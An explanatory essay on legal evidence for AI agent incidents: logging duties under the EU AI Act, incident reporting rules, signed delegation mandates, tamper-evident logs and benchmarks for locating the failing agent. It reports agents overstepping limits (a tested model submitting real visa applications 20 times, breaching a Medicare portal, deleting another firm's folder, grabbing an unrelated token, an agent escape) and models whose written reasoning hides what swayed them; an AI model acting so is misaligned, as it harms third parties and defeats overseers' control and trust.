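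Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, developers have to work out what to log from these purposes. Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match. They must also identify the people who checked the result, which is very close to recording who approved what.

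Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the text of Article 26 from the European Commission. This duty covers only the logs under their control. A deployer whose AI agent runs on the developer's servers may therefore have no logs, and would need a contract that gives it access to them.

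Six months is short compared with the time victims have to sue. The Product Liability Directive gives them three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If someone discovers a year later that an AI system wrongly rejected a job application, the provider may already have deleted the log. The provider could argue that six months was long enough for that system, but a court could disagree because the logs must be kept for an "appropriate" period.

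None of these logging duties applies yet. The amendment that postponed the AI Act's rules on human oversight also postponed the logging rules to the same dates, in December 2027 and August 2028. Neither the logging rules nor the directive would be likely to help the firm in the paper case.

### Telling people what happened

A victim may not know there is anything to ask about. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on the State Department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it 20 times. The department processed none of the applications.

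*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one application dated from May and 19 from August, and that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. If Anthropic had erased its records after three months, it might never have found the May application.

On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's framework for advanced AI had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

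The October statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, so its legal force is doubtful. According to Hoefer, the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report attacks carried out with AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software vendor Emergent, the task force has since advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report, but this is unconfirmed.

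State laws set clearer reporting deadlines but apply to a narrow set of incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of an incident. No escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition so far. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

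Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, and the office judged its disclosure insufficient, although Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required a report at all. The EU's more detailed code of practice for these developers requires a report to include a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause, among other things (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A company without good logs would struggle to write such a report.

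Companies can be slow to report incidents. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. GovAI points out that current rules don't reliably lead to independent investigations, so the public often depends on the company's account of its own accident.

Reporting an incident raises the same problem as keeping a log, because it can give a victim evidence for a lawsuit. US aviation law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages lawsuits, but lets the underlying facts be proved in other ways. A similar rule for AI incidents would make companies more willing to explain what went wrong. The rule would have to leave victims access to the logs, or they would lose more than they gained.

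Congress is also considering rules on logs. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for deploying AI agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says the standards would also help organisations keep an inventory of the AI agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, and revoke its access at any time.

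The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. They could still affect private lawsuits, because a jury can consider a published standard's recommendations when deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care, and a company that ignored them would have to explain why.

### Recording who delegated what

A log entry that reads "purchasing agent ordered paper" doesn't show who sent the agent. Engineers have developed several ways to record this, most of them based on digital signatures. The signer signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with that secret key and hasn't changed since.

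A website can use an agent identifier to see which AI agent is visiting. A user-agent string can serve as one, but anyone can copy it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, so a shop can check that a request came from OpenAI's service. The signature would be good evidence of which company's system made contact, which matters under the Ninth Circuit's approach to computer access. It doesn't show who the user was, what they asked for, or whether the shop had agreed to the visit.

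Blycha and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had validly given it authority. They propose a register, of their own design, that ties each AI agent to a legal person. Someone harmed by a registered agent could use it to find out whom to contact, but a court would still have to decide whether the registered person was negligent. The register would not help with unregistered agents.

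Payment protocols record the user's consent. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed statements called mandates. In that design, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as the type of goods and the highest price. A user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and total. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

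If the employee in the paper case had signed an intent mandate for up to $5,000 of paper, and the supplier had received it with the $50,000 order, the supplier could hardly claim to have relied on the AI agent's apparent authority. It would also struggle under the UNCITRAL rule, since it should have known that the buyer didn't expect such an order. If the order had been for $4,900, the mandate would have helped the supplier just as much as it helps the buyer here, by showing that the employee had authorized the purchase.

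A valid mandate proves that somebody used the employee's key to approve those terms. It doesn't prove that the employee read them, that the employer had authorized the spending, or that a thief hadn't picked up an unlocked phone. It also doesn't show why the AI agent chose this supplier. The signed cart looks the same whether or not the developer takes a commission from certain shops. A payment mandate also doesn't cover other acts, such as deleting a folder.

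Tamper-evident logs protect the record after the event. Software computes a hash of each entry, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the entry. Each new entry contains the hash of the one before it:

hash of entry 3 = H(contents of entry 3 + hash of entry 2)

If someone changes entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3, and anyone who checks the chain will notice. A company that controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent that, it can regularly send the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor or its customer. After that, it can't rewrite the earlier entries without contradicting the outsider's copy.

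The term "tamper-proof" in the Stop Rogue AI Act is therefore a slight overstatement, because the method detects changes but doesn't prevent them. It also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it or whether the software left something out. If an AI agent runs a command outside the system that records its actions, the log will be missing that command even though the chain is intact. A log is more reliable if ordinary software writes it and the AI agent can't edit it. US courts already accept hashes to authenticate copied data. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing their hashes, without having to testify about it at trial.

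### Finding the responsible step

Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. When dozens of AI agents pass work to each other, the log may run to thousands of entries, and the mistake that mattered may come long before anything visibly goes wrong.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the agent responsible for a failed task and the step where it made the decisive error. Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems, each made up of several AI agents. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

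The paper's definition of a decisive error resembles the but-for test. A step qualifies if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several steps qualify, the earliest is decisive. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time. Showing a model the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going through the log one step at a time worked better for identifying the step.

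Later methods did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) asked a model to infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure from about 17% to 47% on Who&When's logs of automatically generated systems, and from 12% to 29% on logs of hand-designed systems.

Microsoft's *AgentRx* (2026) turns the rules for a task into checks, applies them to each step, and gives a model the list of violations with the evidence for each. On 115 failed runs, including customer service and web tasks, it located the critical step considerably more often than a model that was only asked to read the log. The list would also be useful in court, because a lawyer can challenge each violation separately. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compared logs of only what each agent produced with logs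 that also included what each agent received. The fuller logs improved accuracy by as much as 76% in relative terms. A company that records only its agents' outputs may therefore be losing the evidence that explains those outputs.

These results don't justify letting a model decide who pays. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a method's known error rate before admitting expert evidence, and a method that misses the critical step about half the time would be hard to get admitted. The Who&When tests used models that are now well out of date, so current ones may do much better. But most of the failures in these datasets are unsuccessful tasks, such as questions the agents answered incorrectly, rather than injuries to strangers.

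Better models would still leave a legal gap, because the benchmarks identify a piece of software, while a court needs a person or company. If one company built all the agents, it hardly matters to the victim which of them failed. If several companies supplied them, which agent failed can affect each company's share of the liability, but the earliest error is not always the most blameworthy. The purchasing agent's decisive error may have been saving a large catalogue, which was harmless in itself. A jury would care more about why the agent could delete another firm's files three steps later.

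### Stated reasons and private data

Many logs include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but a lawyer should be cautious about treating it as evidence of why the agent did something. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's only 39%.

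Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But a model's written reason isn't proof of its real one, and an explanation it produces afterward, like the "confession" in the PocketOS case, is even weaker evidence. Courts can put more trust in records of actions, such as which command ran and which permission allowed it. Written reasoning is more useful for showing what information the system had. If the system wrote before the deletion that the folder belonged to another firm, it had evidently processed that fact, whatever its reason for going ahead.

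Good logs also contain a lot of private information. An AI agent that reads someone's email to book a trip may copy medical appointments, passwords and other people's messages into its log. A thief who stole the log would get all of this, and another AI agent might find it too, much as the one at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file.

Lawsuits can expose this information too. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. That duty ended in September, but in November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The users were not parties to the case and had no reason to expect lawyers to read what they had typed.

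European data protection law generally requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. A company can reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data by storing sensitive text separately from the record of actions, deleting the text sooner, and keeping a hash of it in the log. If another copy turns up in a dispute, the hash can show whether that copy is genuine, but if no copy survives, the hash proves only that some text existed.

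Much of the most useful evidence isn't especially private. In the paper case, the log needs to show that the purchasing agent deleted a certain folder at 9:05, that the IT manager's permission from March allowed it, and that nobody had to approve it. The employer could keep those entries for years without keeping a copy of the folder's contents.
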